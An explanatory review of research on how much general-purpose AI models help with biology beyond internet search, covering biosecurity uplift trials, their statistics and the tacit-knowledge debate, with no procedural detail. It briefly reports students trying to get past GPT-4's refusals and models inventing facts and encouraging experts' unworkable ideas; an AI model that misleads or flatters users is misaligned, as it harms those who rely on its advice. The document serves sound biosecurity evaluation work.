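# When general-purpose AI will help with biology substantially more than the internet does

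## What does an edge over the internet mean, and how is it measured?

General-purpose AI models are large language models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, trained on text about many subjects. People use them to look up facts about biology, plan experiments and work out why an experiment failed. Much of what the models tell them is also in papers, textbooks and videos that a search engine can find, so researchers ask how much more the models help than the internet alone. The answer matters for research and teaching, and for biosecurity, the effort to keep people from deliberately making or releasing harmful organisms. Much of the evidence comes from biosecurity research.

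Early sceptics of AI's biosecurity risk argued that a chatbot could give a malicious person nothing that a search engine didn't. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the pandemic-preparedness non-profit SecureBio, disagrees. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* he sees "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between typing a question to get one synthesised answer and searching for the pieces alone, probably without success. Settling the dispute requires comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet. This comparison measures what is usually called uplift, or how much better people do at a task with AI than comparable people do without it.

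### General-purpose models and biological design tools

Biological design tools are specialised models that learn from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of its amino acids. Before 2020, according to Transformer, a laboratory could spend months or years and hundreds of thousands of dollars determining a single shape; AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million. Other tools propose new proteins or generate long stretches of DNA. Such tools are hard to compare with the internet, because nobody could have looked up most of these shapes before AlphaFold predicted them.

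Users of the tools also need to know what to enter and how to read the results. Transformer's reporter, who holds a PhD in neuroscience, searched AlphaFold's database for a half-remembered protein and understood little of the results page. A general-purpose model could explain the terms on that page in plain language. The debate about beginners therefore centres on general-purpose models, though these are getting harder to separate from the specialised tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), describes systems in which a language model plans the work and calls other software to do it. It also reports that Claude, working on its own, has designed new protein binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target), and that experiments confirmed the designs. Uplift measured from a general-purpose model today may therefore come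 partly from the tools it can use.

### Uplift and its two measures

Testing a model's knowledge is not enough to measure uplift, which also depends on what people can do with the internet alone. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 exam questions correctly. If a student with a search engine also gets 90, the model adds nothing to the student's accuracy. If the student gets 10, the model could add a great deal, provided the student asks it the right things and believes the right answers. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) criticizes an early and much-cited classroom exercise for omitting this comparison. The exercise showed what students could learn from chatbots but not what they could have learned from the internet.

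Human uplift studies can measure AI's edge over the internet. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines them as studies of how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task, relative to a control group. Most are randomised controlled trials, in which researchers randomly assign people to use either AI plus the internet or the internet alone. The AI group also has the internet because a real user would. Because assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in talent and motivation, so a difference in their results suggests that the AI had an effect. However, participants know which group they are in, so some of the measured effect may come from what they expect AI to do for them, and researchers can't fully remove this problem.

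*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares the different ways leading organisations use the word "uplift". The research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute uses the word for harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant the improvement from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. The word also suggests a benefit, although a trial can find no effect or a harmful one.

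When the outcome is success or failure, the result can be reported as a risk ratio or as a difference in percentage points. The risk ratio is *p*₁ / *p*₀, where *p*₁ is the share of people who succeed with AI and *p*₀ is the share who succeed with the internet alone. The difference is *p*₁ − *p*₀. If 0.5% of the internet-only group and 2.5% of the AI group complete a hard task, the risk ratio is 5, but the difference is only 2 points, or 20 more successes per 1,000 people. If half the internet-only group and three quarters of the AI group complete an easier task, the risk ratio is only 1.5, but the difference is 25 points, or 250 more successes per 1,000 people.

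The difference and the ratio measure different things. The difference, multiplied by the number of people who try, gives the expected number of extra successes, which matters most to someone worried about consequences. The ratio shows how strongly AI shifts a given person's odds, but its maximum depends on the task. If 40% succeed without AI, the ratio cannot exceed 2.5. Some studies instead report an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure in the two groups. For rare outcomes it is close to the risk ratio (5.1 in the first example above), but for common ones it is much larger (3 in the second, against 1.5), so a reader who confuses the two will overestimate the effect. It is safest to print the raw percentages beside the ratio, as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) does.

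Rare successes cause a further problem because small trials may record few or none. With 75 people in each group and true success rates of 0.5% and 2.5%, the internet-only group would have no successes in about two trials out of three, making it impossible to calculate the ratio of the two groups' success rates. The 2026 *Principles* recommend that researchers accept a new causal claim only if chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in 200 trials. By the standard formula, a trial in this example would need roughly 1,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of meeting that bar. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with the people who ran them, only three had more than 1,000 participants in total, and the median was 110.

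*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes from a trial run with volunteers that researchers should stop testing whether uplift occurred and instead describe in detail how AI changes the way people work. That advice is hard to use for an official who has to make a decision. A compromise is to count how many steps of a task each person completes, which provides information even when almost nobody finishes the task.

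### Knowledge, computer work and laboratory work

Claims about AI and biology rest on three levels of evidence, which public discussion often confuses. At the first level, researchers test what a model knows by giving it written questions, often multiple-choice, and comparing its score with that of experts. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, written to be hard to answer by searching the internet. Researchers can repeat such tests cheaply on every new model. But no user takes part, so the score is at most a hint about uplift.

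The second level is what a person can do with a model at a computer: answer difficult questions, analyse data, write code, plan an experiment on paper. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners up to 13 hours for the longest tasks of this kind ("in silico" means on a computer). The models working alone often scored higher than the beginners using them. A person can do worse than the model alone by asking vague questions or overruling correct answers. Getting the best performance from a model, which researchers call elicitation, is a skill, so a trial measures the users' skill at elicitation as well as the model's ability.

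The third level is the wet lab, where people work by hand on cells, DNA and other materials. Here the obstacle is often tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Hong and colleagues give the examples of sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. A beginner can read instructions to keep a sample free of contamination and still lack the habits needed to do it.

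Test writers have tried to test tacit knowledge with written questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two of its models, describes one such set. Its "tacit knowledge" questions are ones that an outsider could answer only by tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field, and its "troubleshooting" questions have answers known only to people who have tried the procedure. Because every answer has to fit into a multiple-choice option, a high score shows that a model has absorbed what insiders know and can state, but not that a beginner who read it could carry out the procedure correctly. How much of a barrier tacit knowledge poses is disputed, and Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that calls it overstated.

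Evidence from one level of testing does not establish what would happen at another. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting AI tests, and many thought that planning on paper was a highly dubious stand-in for the real activity. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests, computer tasks and laboratory work. Laboratory trials are limited too, because they usually cover a few procedures with the equipment already in the room, while a real project includes finding money, space and materials.

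### Novices and trained biologists

Uplift depends on the user. A trained biologist, someone with graduate training or professional experience, already has much of the tacit knowledge that a novice lacks and knows enough to spot a wrong answer. Chan and colleagues expect specialists to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting in their own field. They think people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and check the answers. This is more a reasoned expectation than a finding, but it suggests that a trial on beginners alone could miss the group that benefits most.

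"Novice" covers a wide range of people. Zhang and colleagues accepted people who reported little or no experience with complex biological experiments; ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. Hong and colleagues allowed up to two weeks of hands-on practice in the relevant techniques, and half of their participants were studying biological subjects. An OpenAI risk threshold, quoted in the AI Lab Watch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, goes further and defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". When two studies disagree about novices, a useful first check is whether they studied the same sort of people. Biosecurity researchers also cannot recruit the people they are worried about, so students usually stand in for them.

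### A comparison that moves

Control groups in AI trials can easily get access to AI, whereas those in drug trials can rarely get the drug. Participants can open a chatbot on their phones, and the search engine may show them AI output without being asked. By default, Google places an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model, above its ordinary results. Pew Research Center found AI summaries on 18% of the Google searches it studied in March 2025, and on 53% of those with ten or more words. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent Google 11,500 queries in December 2025. Overviews appeared on 51.5% of the queries representing real users' searches and on 94.6% of complex explanatory questions. One of their sample questions is what determines whether a phosphorylated protein is on or off, which a novice in an internet-only group might well type.

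These studies used different mixes of queries, so their figures do not form one trend line. A single company's count shows the trend better. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reports that the share of queries with an overview rose from about 15% to about 43% in data from the analytics firm Similarweb.

If the internet-only group gets help from AI, it does better and the measured uplift shrinks, even though AI is helping more people than before. Researchers therefore have to block AI for that group. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to search through Google's "Web" tab, which omits AI overviews, but they could not rule out that someone used a chatbot elsewhere. In their 2025 laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues used firewalls on the devices and the network to block overviews and chatbot sites. Neither method removes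 web pages written with AI, a problem that McCaslin and colleagues also point out.

The measured edge also depends on which internet the model is compared with. Anthropic has described its control condition as "2023 level online resources", and the OpenAI threshold refers to tools available in 2021. Comparing with an internet without AI measures everything that AI has added since, while comparing with what people have today, including free chatbots and AI search, measures only what one new model adds. The two results can differ widely. If each of eight successive models raises the success rate by a fifth over the one before, each step looks small, but together they more than quadruple the original rate. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem.

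Users' skill also changes. Another of these practitioners, who works at an AI company, expected little uplift for a person who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. A trial that finds a small effect among first-time users may therefore understate how much the same model would help practised users a year later.

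## Why would the edge grow as general-purpose models improve?

Researchers who expect AI's edge over the internet to grow argue from three premises. The first is that most of the biology a person needs is already public. The second is that people lose time, or fail, because they have to find the right pieces, fit them together and apply them to their own problem. The third is that when developers make a general-purpose model better at reading and reasoning, it also gets better at biology, whether or not they intended this. If all three hold, a model that adds almost nothing to a search engine today should add more with each generation, provided that search engines don't improve as fast.

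### Where the argument came from

OpenAI relied on the first two premises in March 2023. For its *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document about the new model, it engaged more than 50 experts to look for risks. Testers interested in weapons proliferation researched a set of questions with GPT-4 and with ordinary search engines. They finished sooner with GPT-4, sometimes by several hours, and OpenAI reported no loss of accuracy. It concluded that a key risk was the model's ability to produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" in a form that non-experts could understand. Saving a few hours is an advantage, but it doesn't mean that GPT-4 let anyone do something they couldn't do before. A person quoted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) said that GPT-4 didn't really seem to provide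 the scientific steps that come after obtaining materials.

Three months later, Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, set out the argument more fully in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), which introduced the term "biological design tools". He expected these tools to raise the limit of what experts could do, and language models to make existing abilities available to more people. He left open whether people learned better from the language models of 2023 than from search engines, but argued that the models had properties search engines lack, so people could come to learn better from them or their successors. He called most of the risks speculative and asked for studies comparing AI with the internet.

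In July 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* described the help its models added over the internet as "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". The assessment followed more than 150 hours of testing with biosecurity experts. The models sometimes gave expert-level answers, though not often in most of the areas studied, and larger models did better. Anthropic withheld the details because they were sensitive, so outsiders could not check how fast the help was growing. Rocco Casagrande, whose firm Gryphon Scientific did the testing, said in Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* that the models were a lot more capable at science than he had expected.

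### How well the premises hold up

Even people who agree that the edge will grow disagree about the first premise. The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons* reports OpenAI's view that information about biological hazards is "relatively easy" to find online without AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks this was never entirely true. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says that a search engine could not supply certain key steps or much of the practical know-how, and that by the end of 2023 language models were already providing more than a search engine could for some steps.

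How large the edge can become depends on which side of this disagreement is right. If everything can be found by searching, a model can save effort and help people who search badly, but a patient and able searcher gains only time. If some of the know-how isn't on any page that a searcher would find, the model could help that searcher too, because it might have pieced the know-how together from remarks scattered across papers, books and forums.

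Under the third premise, a company that tries to build a better coding assistant may also end up with a better biology tutor. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) notes that the training text ranges "from financial models to fanfiction" and includes scientific papers, books and online discussions of biology. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded substantial advances since May 2024 in both general scientific reasoning and tests of expertise relevant to biological weapons. The premise predicts that the two would rise together, although a developer could also have added more biology to the training.

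In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Aidan Peppin of the AI company Cohere and colleagues doubt that general training is enough. They cite work in which general models struggled to beat specialised ones, and advise governments to concentrate on models built or adapted for biology. General models' scores on biology tests have risen sharply since then, which weakens this objection. But more training on text may help less with skills that nobody has described.

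The premise is also an extrapolation. Amodei says most objections to his view fail to appreciate the exponential trend in AI, but he grants that the trend's continuation "is not certain" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

### What a model can do that a search engine can't

A model's simplest advantage is that it can combine sources, which Götting stressed in Transformer. The explanation for a failed experiment may be split between a methods paper, an equipment manual and an old forum thread, and a person using a search engine has to notice that the three are related. Anthropic adds that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, so a good model would also save the reader from deciding which page to believe.

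A model can also fit its advice to the user. Published instructions reflect conditions in the laboratory where they were written, and small differences in water, equipment or materials can make them fail elsewhere. A user can tell a chatbot what equipment they have and which step went wrong. But the quality of the advice depends on that description, and a beginner may not know to mention details such as the water.

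For this reason, Sandbrink emphasized a model's ability to mention things that the user didn't know to ask about. His example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. According to one hypothesis, its lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, missed a basic fact about the organism he was working with. If so, he could hardly have searched for it, because he hadn't grasped its importance. When Sandbrink tested ChatGPT in June 2023, it readily explained the point. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sandbrink already knew which fact was missing and, as he acknowledges, the cult had other reasons for failing.

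Conversation may help most with troubleshooting. Amodei compares it to technical support, where an expert on the phone can help someone who knows little about computers fix a complicated fault by suggesting one thing, hearing the result and suggesting another. He imagines this process lasting weeks or months in the laboratory. Images would help because a beginner can photograph a problem they can't describe. Sandbrink expected models to provide pictures and video too, and Abi Olvera says in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay otherwise sceptical of AI's help in the laboratory, that AI systems can give real-time video feedback on how a person handles samples.

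The last channel is the software that models can run. Sandbrink expected AI agents, which plan work and call other programs, to break scientific projects into manageable pieces and eventually to instruct laboratory robots. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects biologists to send their questions to agents, which will run a set of specialised tools and explain the results in plain language. The supply of such tools is growing, so an agent could become more useful even if the language model inside it stayed the same. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023–2024 as in the previous four years.

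Sandbrink also mentions that more groups may attempt a difficult laboratory project if an AI assistant makes it look achievable. The number of successes would then rise even if each group's chance of success stayed the same.

### A task with five steps

A simple calculation shows how gradual improvement in an AI model's advice could produce a sudden change in what people achieve. Suppose a task has five necessary steps, and success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at the others. A person with probability *p* of getting each step right completes the task with probability *p*⁵. The last column of the table assumes that one of the five steps is hands-on work that AI doesn't improve and that succeeds 10% of the time.

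| Chance at each step that AI can help with | AI helps with all five steps | AI helps with four; the fifth stays at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 7.8% | 1.3% |
| 70% | 16.8% | 2.4% |
| 80% | 32.8% | 4.1% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 6.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

In the middle column, raising the success rate per step from 50% to 60% adds fewer than five percentage points to the final success rate, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 26. Someone who counted only finished tasks would see little improvement for several generations of models and then a jump, even though the success rate per step had risen by ten points each time. A small trial could easily miss the early gains.

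In relative terms, however, the early gains are larger. Raising the success rate at each step from 50% to 60% multiplies the final success rate by 2.5, while raising it from 80% to 90% multiplies it by only 1.8. A modest improvement at each step can therefore produce a large ratio. Amodei writes that models may have been doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in some areas by mid-2025. In the five-step model, raising the success rate at each step from 50% to about 57% would double the final rate, and raising it to about 62% would triple it.

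In the last column, which includes a bottleneck, raising the other four steps from 50% to 80% still increases the success rate more than sixfold, from 0.6% to 4.1%. But 96 people in 100 still fail, and even perfect advice on the other four steps cannot take success above 10%. Both camps in the debate can find support in this column. The 35 extra successes per 1,000 attempts matter to someone worried about rare catastrophes, while the high failure rate supports those who argue that a typical beginner still can't do the task.

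Real steps are not independent, because a careful, well-trained person tends to do well at all of them, and this can greatly change how many people finish. Suppose that half of the people who try have a 90% chance at every step and the other half have a 10% chance. The average is 50%, as in the first row, but 29.5% of people finish instead of 3.1%, and nearly all of them come from the stronger half. If AI raises the weaker half from 10% to 30% at each step, the average rises to 60%, but the share who finish barely changes. If AI instead raises the stronger half from 90% to 100%, the average rises only to 55%, but half of all the people finish. On these numbers, the edge for trained people would become visible long before the edge for novices.

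People can also try again. Someone with a 50% chance at each attempt and three attempts per step gets through each step 87.5% of the time and through all five 51% of the time. Someone who tried the hands-on step ten times, with a 10% chance each time, would succeed at least once in 65% of cases. A difficult step is therefore less of a bottleneck when materials are cheap and failure is obvious than when an early mistake goes unnoticed and ruins everything after it, or when a person repeats the same mistake each time. The simple model leaves out good troubleshooting advice, which would help with both of these problems.

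### Was information ever the constraint?

Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence available in late 2024 and found no sign that language models significantly increased the risk of a biological attack over the internet alone. They also object to the reasoning behind the concern, because finding information is usually an early stage of a harmful project, and the people involved still need equipment, materials and laboratory skill. They cite some estimates that only 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They knew of no study that linked better information from a language model to success at the later stages.

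This is the bottleneck in the last column of the table, and it limits the growth argument without refuting it. Better advice on the other steps still raises the success rate, as long as the chance of completing the hard step is above zero. Peppin and colleagues also say that their findings offer no conclusions about future models and that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the risk. They ask for evidence that proponents had not supplied. The critical essay *Propaganda or Science* turns this demand into a rule that people should restrict models only if they have evidence that a lack of the kind of information a model can provide is a significant obstacle. That seems a fair test for a restriction, but it is less useful for predicting whether the edge will grow, because the edge can grow even if the lack of information is only a small obstacle.

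Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who studies the history of weapons programmes, raises a deeper objection in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She argues that written instructions, however detailed, leave out much of what their writers know. When the Soviet Union moved production of one weapon to a new site, the staff there had extensive instructions and samples but still could not make it. Scientists from the original institute had to come and work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took three more years of experiments. The whole effort took five years, even in a state programme with professional staff. She adds that the historical record doesn't support the claim, repeated for each new biological technology since the 1980s, that it would make expertise unnecessary.

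Sandbrink anticipated part of this objection by dividing tacit knowledge into kinds. He thought AI would do little for physical skill, such as skilled use of a pipette (a tool for moving small volumes of liquid). He expected it to help with undocumented tricks that a person could put into words if asked, and with "communal knowledge", which comes from bringing many fields together. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses the same term for what a particular team learns by working together, which no member fully possesses and which tends to vanish when the team splits up. A model trained on the literature of many fields could plausibly supply Sandbrink's kind of communal knowledge but not hers, which no text contains. How relevant the Soviet case is to AI depends on which kind was missing at the new site, and on whether a beginner's task is as hard as industrial-scale weapons production.

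Others think the critics overrate tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. From this and other cases, they derive elements of success in technical projects that a language model can describe in words. But the example comes from chemistry, and Olvera explains that biology is less forgiving because a trace of contamination that a chemist could ignore may be a living organism that multiplies until it takes over the sample. A reader with laboratory experience commented on her essay that she exaggerates, since most of the work needs only ordinary coordination and first-year chemistry. If that reader is right, tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than the critics think, but a beginner with only the internet would also do fairly well,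 so the model would add less.

Models also give bad advice, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley observes that people who need a model's help cannot tell when it is wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* calls this the fundamental paradox of uplift, and reports that Anthropic's evaluators found its models regularly invented facts and encouraged experts' unworkable ideas. Sandbrink predicted in 2023 that invented facts would probably disappear as models improved, but they had not disappeared by 2026.

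The paradox is serious while models are fairly accurate and fades if they become very accurate. Anthropic's experts noted in 2023 that a harmful project often requires many accurate pieces of information in a row. Suppose a task needs 20, and the errors are independent. A novice who can't check the advice, which is right 90% of the time, gets all 20 right in 12% of cases. A trained person who catches and corrects half of the errors raises the accuracy to 95% and gets all 20 right in 36% of cases. If the model's accuracy rises to 99%, the novice gets all 20 right in 82% of cases and the trained person in 90%. These figures cover only the advice, which the novice still has to carry out.

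Automation may also make the hands-on work easier. Olvera thinks tacit knowledge is a barrier today but not a permanent one, because engineers can build a skilled person's small adjustments into automated equipment. For now they do this one procedure at a time, with experts calibrating each machine. Even the most sceptical biosecurity experts she interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI, could eventually make such expertise transferable. In the five-step model, raising the chance of success at the hands-on step from 10% to 50%, while the other four steps stay at 80%, would raise overall success from 4.1% to 20.5%. That is a gain of more than 16 points, compared with 3.5 points from all the earlier improvement in advice.

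## What did the first comparisons with internet research find?

The claim that chatbots add almost nothing to a search engine comes largely from three trials published in 2024. A classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had suggested the opposite a year earlier. Developers have since replaced every model in these studies with far stronger ones, so the results describe only older models. They still matter because people still cite them, often as evidence for more than they showed.

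### From a classroom to a controlled trial

Soice, Rocha and colleagues describe the MIT exercise in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023). Students and instructors without scientific training worked in three groups of three or four and spent an hour asking chatbots how an untrained person might cause a pandemic. They used GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several openly available models, all now generations out of date. The chatbots outlined the stages of such a project and pointed to published work. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make dangerous capabilities accessible to people with little or no laboratory training, though they granted that the 2023 chatbots could not yet guide a beginner through the whole process.

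The exercise can't support such a broad conclusion. No group worked without chatbots, and the only data were the groups' own reports of what they had learned. Participants could also use search engines on their personal devices, so the reports mix what they learned from chatbots with what they found by searching. Soice and colleagues acknowledge these limits, calling the work a qualitative classroom exercise rather than a rigorous set of experiments, and say they published it because the results worried them.

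*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, made the missing comparison between internet research with and without a language model. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote a plan. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member. For each of four fictional scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two others each had the internet plus one of two language models. RAND did not name the models, which date from the summer of 2023.

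Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, marked every plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first marked the plans alone, then discussed them over two days and marked them again. A plan's viability score is the geometric mean of its biological and operational marks, which is the square root of their product. This penalises lopsided plans, because marks of 9 and 1 have an average of 5 but a geometric mean of 3.

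| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the internet-only teams' average. If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. No plan scored near 7, where the "satisfactory" range begins.

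The scores varied much more from team to team than between the teams with AI and those without. Mouton and colleagues also gave models to three extra teams in the third scenario. Two had little experience of either biology or language models and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, whose members were very experienced with language models, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. But the researchers attributed its success to diligent reading of academic papers, not to the model. Its score may also be inflated, because only four experts marked the plan and they skipped the discussion, which had lowered the other plans' marks by more than half a point on average. The researchers concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether the team had AI.

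### What GPT-4 added

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the largest early trial whose size is known. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. The trial used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and several generations of much stronger models have since been released.

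Participants worked alone for up to five hours on five research tasks, one for each stage of a hypothetical project. Experts from Gryphon Scientific, the firm that wrote the tasks, scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. They used ten-point scales to rate accuracy, meaning whether an answer contained the key steps, and completeness, meaning whether it contained the details needed to carry them out.

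The trained biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher on accuracy than those with the internet alone, and the students scored 0.25 points higher. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. People with the model worked no faster and found the tasks no easier. OpenAI warned that the gain in completeness might come partly from how people record answers, because a model writes at length, while someone using a search engine may find a detail and not write it down.

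From these figures, the biologists seem to have gained more than the students. That may be because of their training or because they used a model that refused less often, so the trial can't establish that experts gain more than beginners. OpenAI gave the biologists a special research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly. The students had the ordinary version, and some spent a lot of time trying to get past its refusals. By OpenAI's rough count, about 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with 1% of the biologists'.

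OpenAI reported that none of the gains was statistically significant after it corrected for the number of tests. It had run a separate test for each measure, each task and each set of participants, and running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the tests. With ten tests, a result counts as significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as large no more than 0.5% of the time. In a footnote, OpenAI added that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and made no correction.

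Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called that footnote "extremely dubious". He argued that the correction is meant for researchers who search many possible relationships without a clear hypothesis, and that OpenAI needed only one test because it had one obvious question from the start, whether the model made people more accurate. He thought OpenAI had under-reported a real effect, probably by accident.

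Marcus had two further arguments. The first was that on all five tasks, more of the trained biologists scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, which would happen by chance only once in 32 times, like five coins all landing tails. The second was that on one task, four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of the 25 without it, which he read as a fourfold increase in the chance of success.

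Neither argument adds much evidence. The same people did all five tasks, so the results aren't independent the way coin flips are. If the GPT-4 group happened to include abler biologists, all five results would lean in its favor. As for the fourfold increase, if GPT-4 made no difference, chance would still put at least four of the five high scorers in its group about 17% of the time. Marcus also picked this task out of the five after seeing the results, and the correction for multiple comparisons is meant to guard against that kind of selection.

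Marcus's main point holds up better. A single test of total accuracy fits the question OpenAI asked, and by OpenAI's own account it would have shown a significant gain. But researchers can also mislead themselves by choosing a test after seeing the data, so the best remedy is what he asks for, a larger trial of experts with one test fixed in advance.

OpenAI was closer to this view than its headline finding of "at most a mild uplift" suggests. It read its results as a sign that GPT-4 without refusals may help experts find information. It also pointed out that standard statistical methods are designed to avoid false alarms, whereas in a study meant to give early warning, it is more important to avoid missing a real danger.

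### "No effect found" and "no effect"

Public statements soon dropped most of these qualifications. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that when RAND published its study in January 2024, it concluded that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by anyone other than a state, although it had tested only whether teams wrote better plans. In the same month, according to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a United States commission on biotechnology said that the models did not significantly raise the risk, because they provided no information that wasn't already online. By April, the survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) was citing RAND and OpenAI for the view that current models were no more helpful than internet search, though it added that the samples were small and the results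 inconclusive.

A trial can fail to find a significant difference because the model doesn't help or because the trial is too small to detect the benefit. A confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, helps to distinguish these cases. RAND's published scores give a 95% interval from about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the models could have made the average plan anywhere from about a third worse to almost a quarter better. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". They estimated that their sample could detect a change of about one point, and that they would have needed one ten times larger to detect a change of 0.22 points.

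OpenAI's trial had a similar weakness. By the standard formula, a comparison between two groups of 25 has an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the gain would lift an average person to about the 76th percentile of the internet-only group. After a correction for ten tests, the gain has to lift them to about the 84th. The trial would therefore usually fail to detect the benefit of a moderately useful assistant. Small numbers also limit the 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

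To show that a model has no important effect, researchers must decide beforehand how large a gain would matter, then get a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out a gain that large. OpenAI admitted that it did not know what increase in access to information would be dangerous, so even a much larger trial would not have settled whether the model's effect was dangerous.

Refusals made the models look less useful than they might have been. RAND's teams used models with their safeguards on, and model A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching, which one team said "just saves time". Model B answered more readily, but in small pieces that users had to check against other sources. The trial therefore measured the safeguards along with the models' knowledge. Its results are a fair measure of what an ordinary user could get from those two products in 2023, but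 a poor guide to what the same models could do without safeguards.

The participants also used fairly bare versions of the models. In OpenAI's study, GPT-4 could not browse the web or run code, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* criticised the early studies for testing only "vanilla" models. Meta partly addressed this in the trial reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Teams of two spent six hours on scenarios involving chemical or biological weapons. Some had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with tools for searching the web, retrieving passages from documents and running code. Meta tested versions with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and found no significant uplift from either version, or when their results were combined.

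Meta's result makes it less likely that a lack of tools explains the earlier findings. But like any non-significant result, it does not rule out a real effect, and six hours is little time to learn to use an unfamiliar assistant well. Llama 3 also dates from mid-2024, and far stronger models have followed.

None of the trials involved laboratory work, so a gain on paper may overstate the practical benefit. But the trials also did not measure any help with troubleshooting that a model could give once experiments began.

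Marking also introduced distortions. In OpenAI's scheme, as Walsh notes, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for the correct steps after it, and so could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. The scheme reflected the fact that an early failure would stop the work in practice, but it would have made a model that helped only with later steps seem useless. Walsh also suggests comparing why RAND's plans fell short, since two plans with the same low score may have had different faults.

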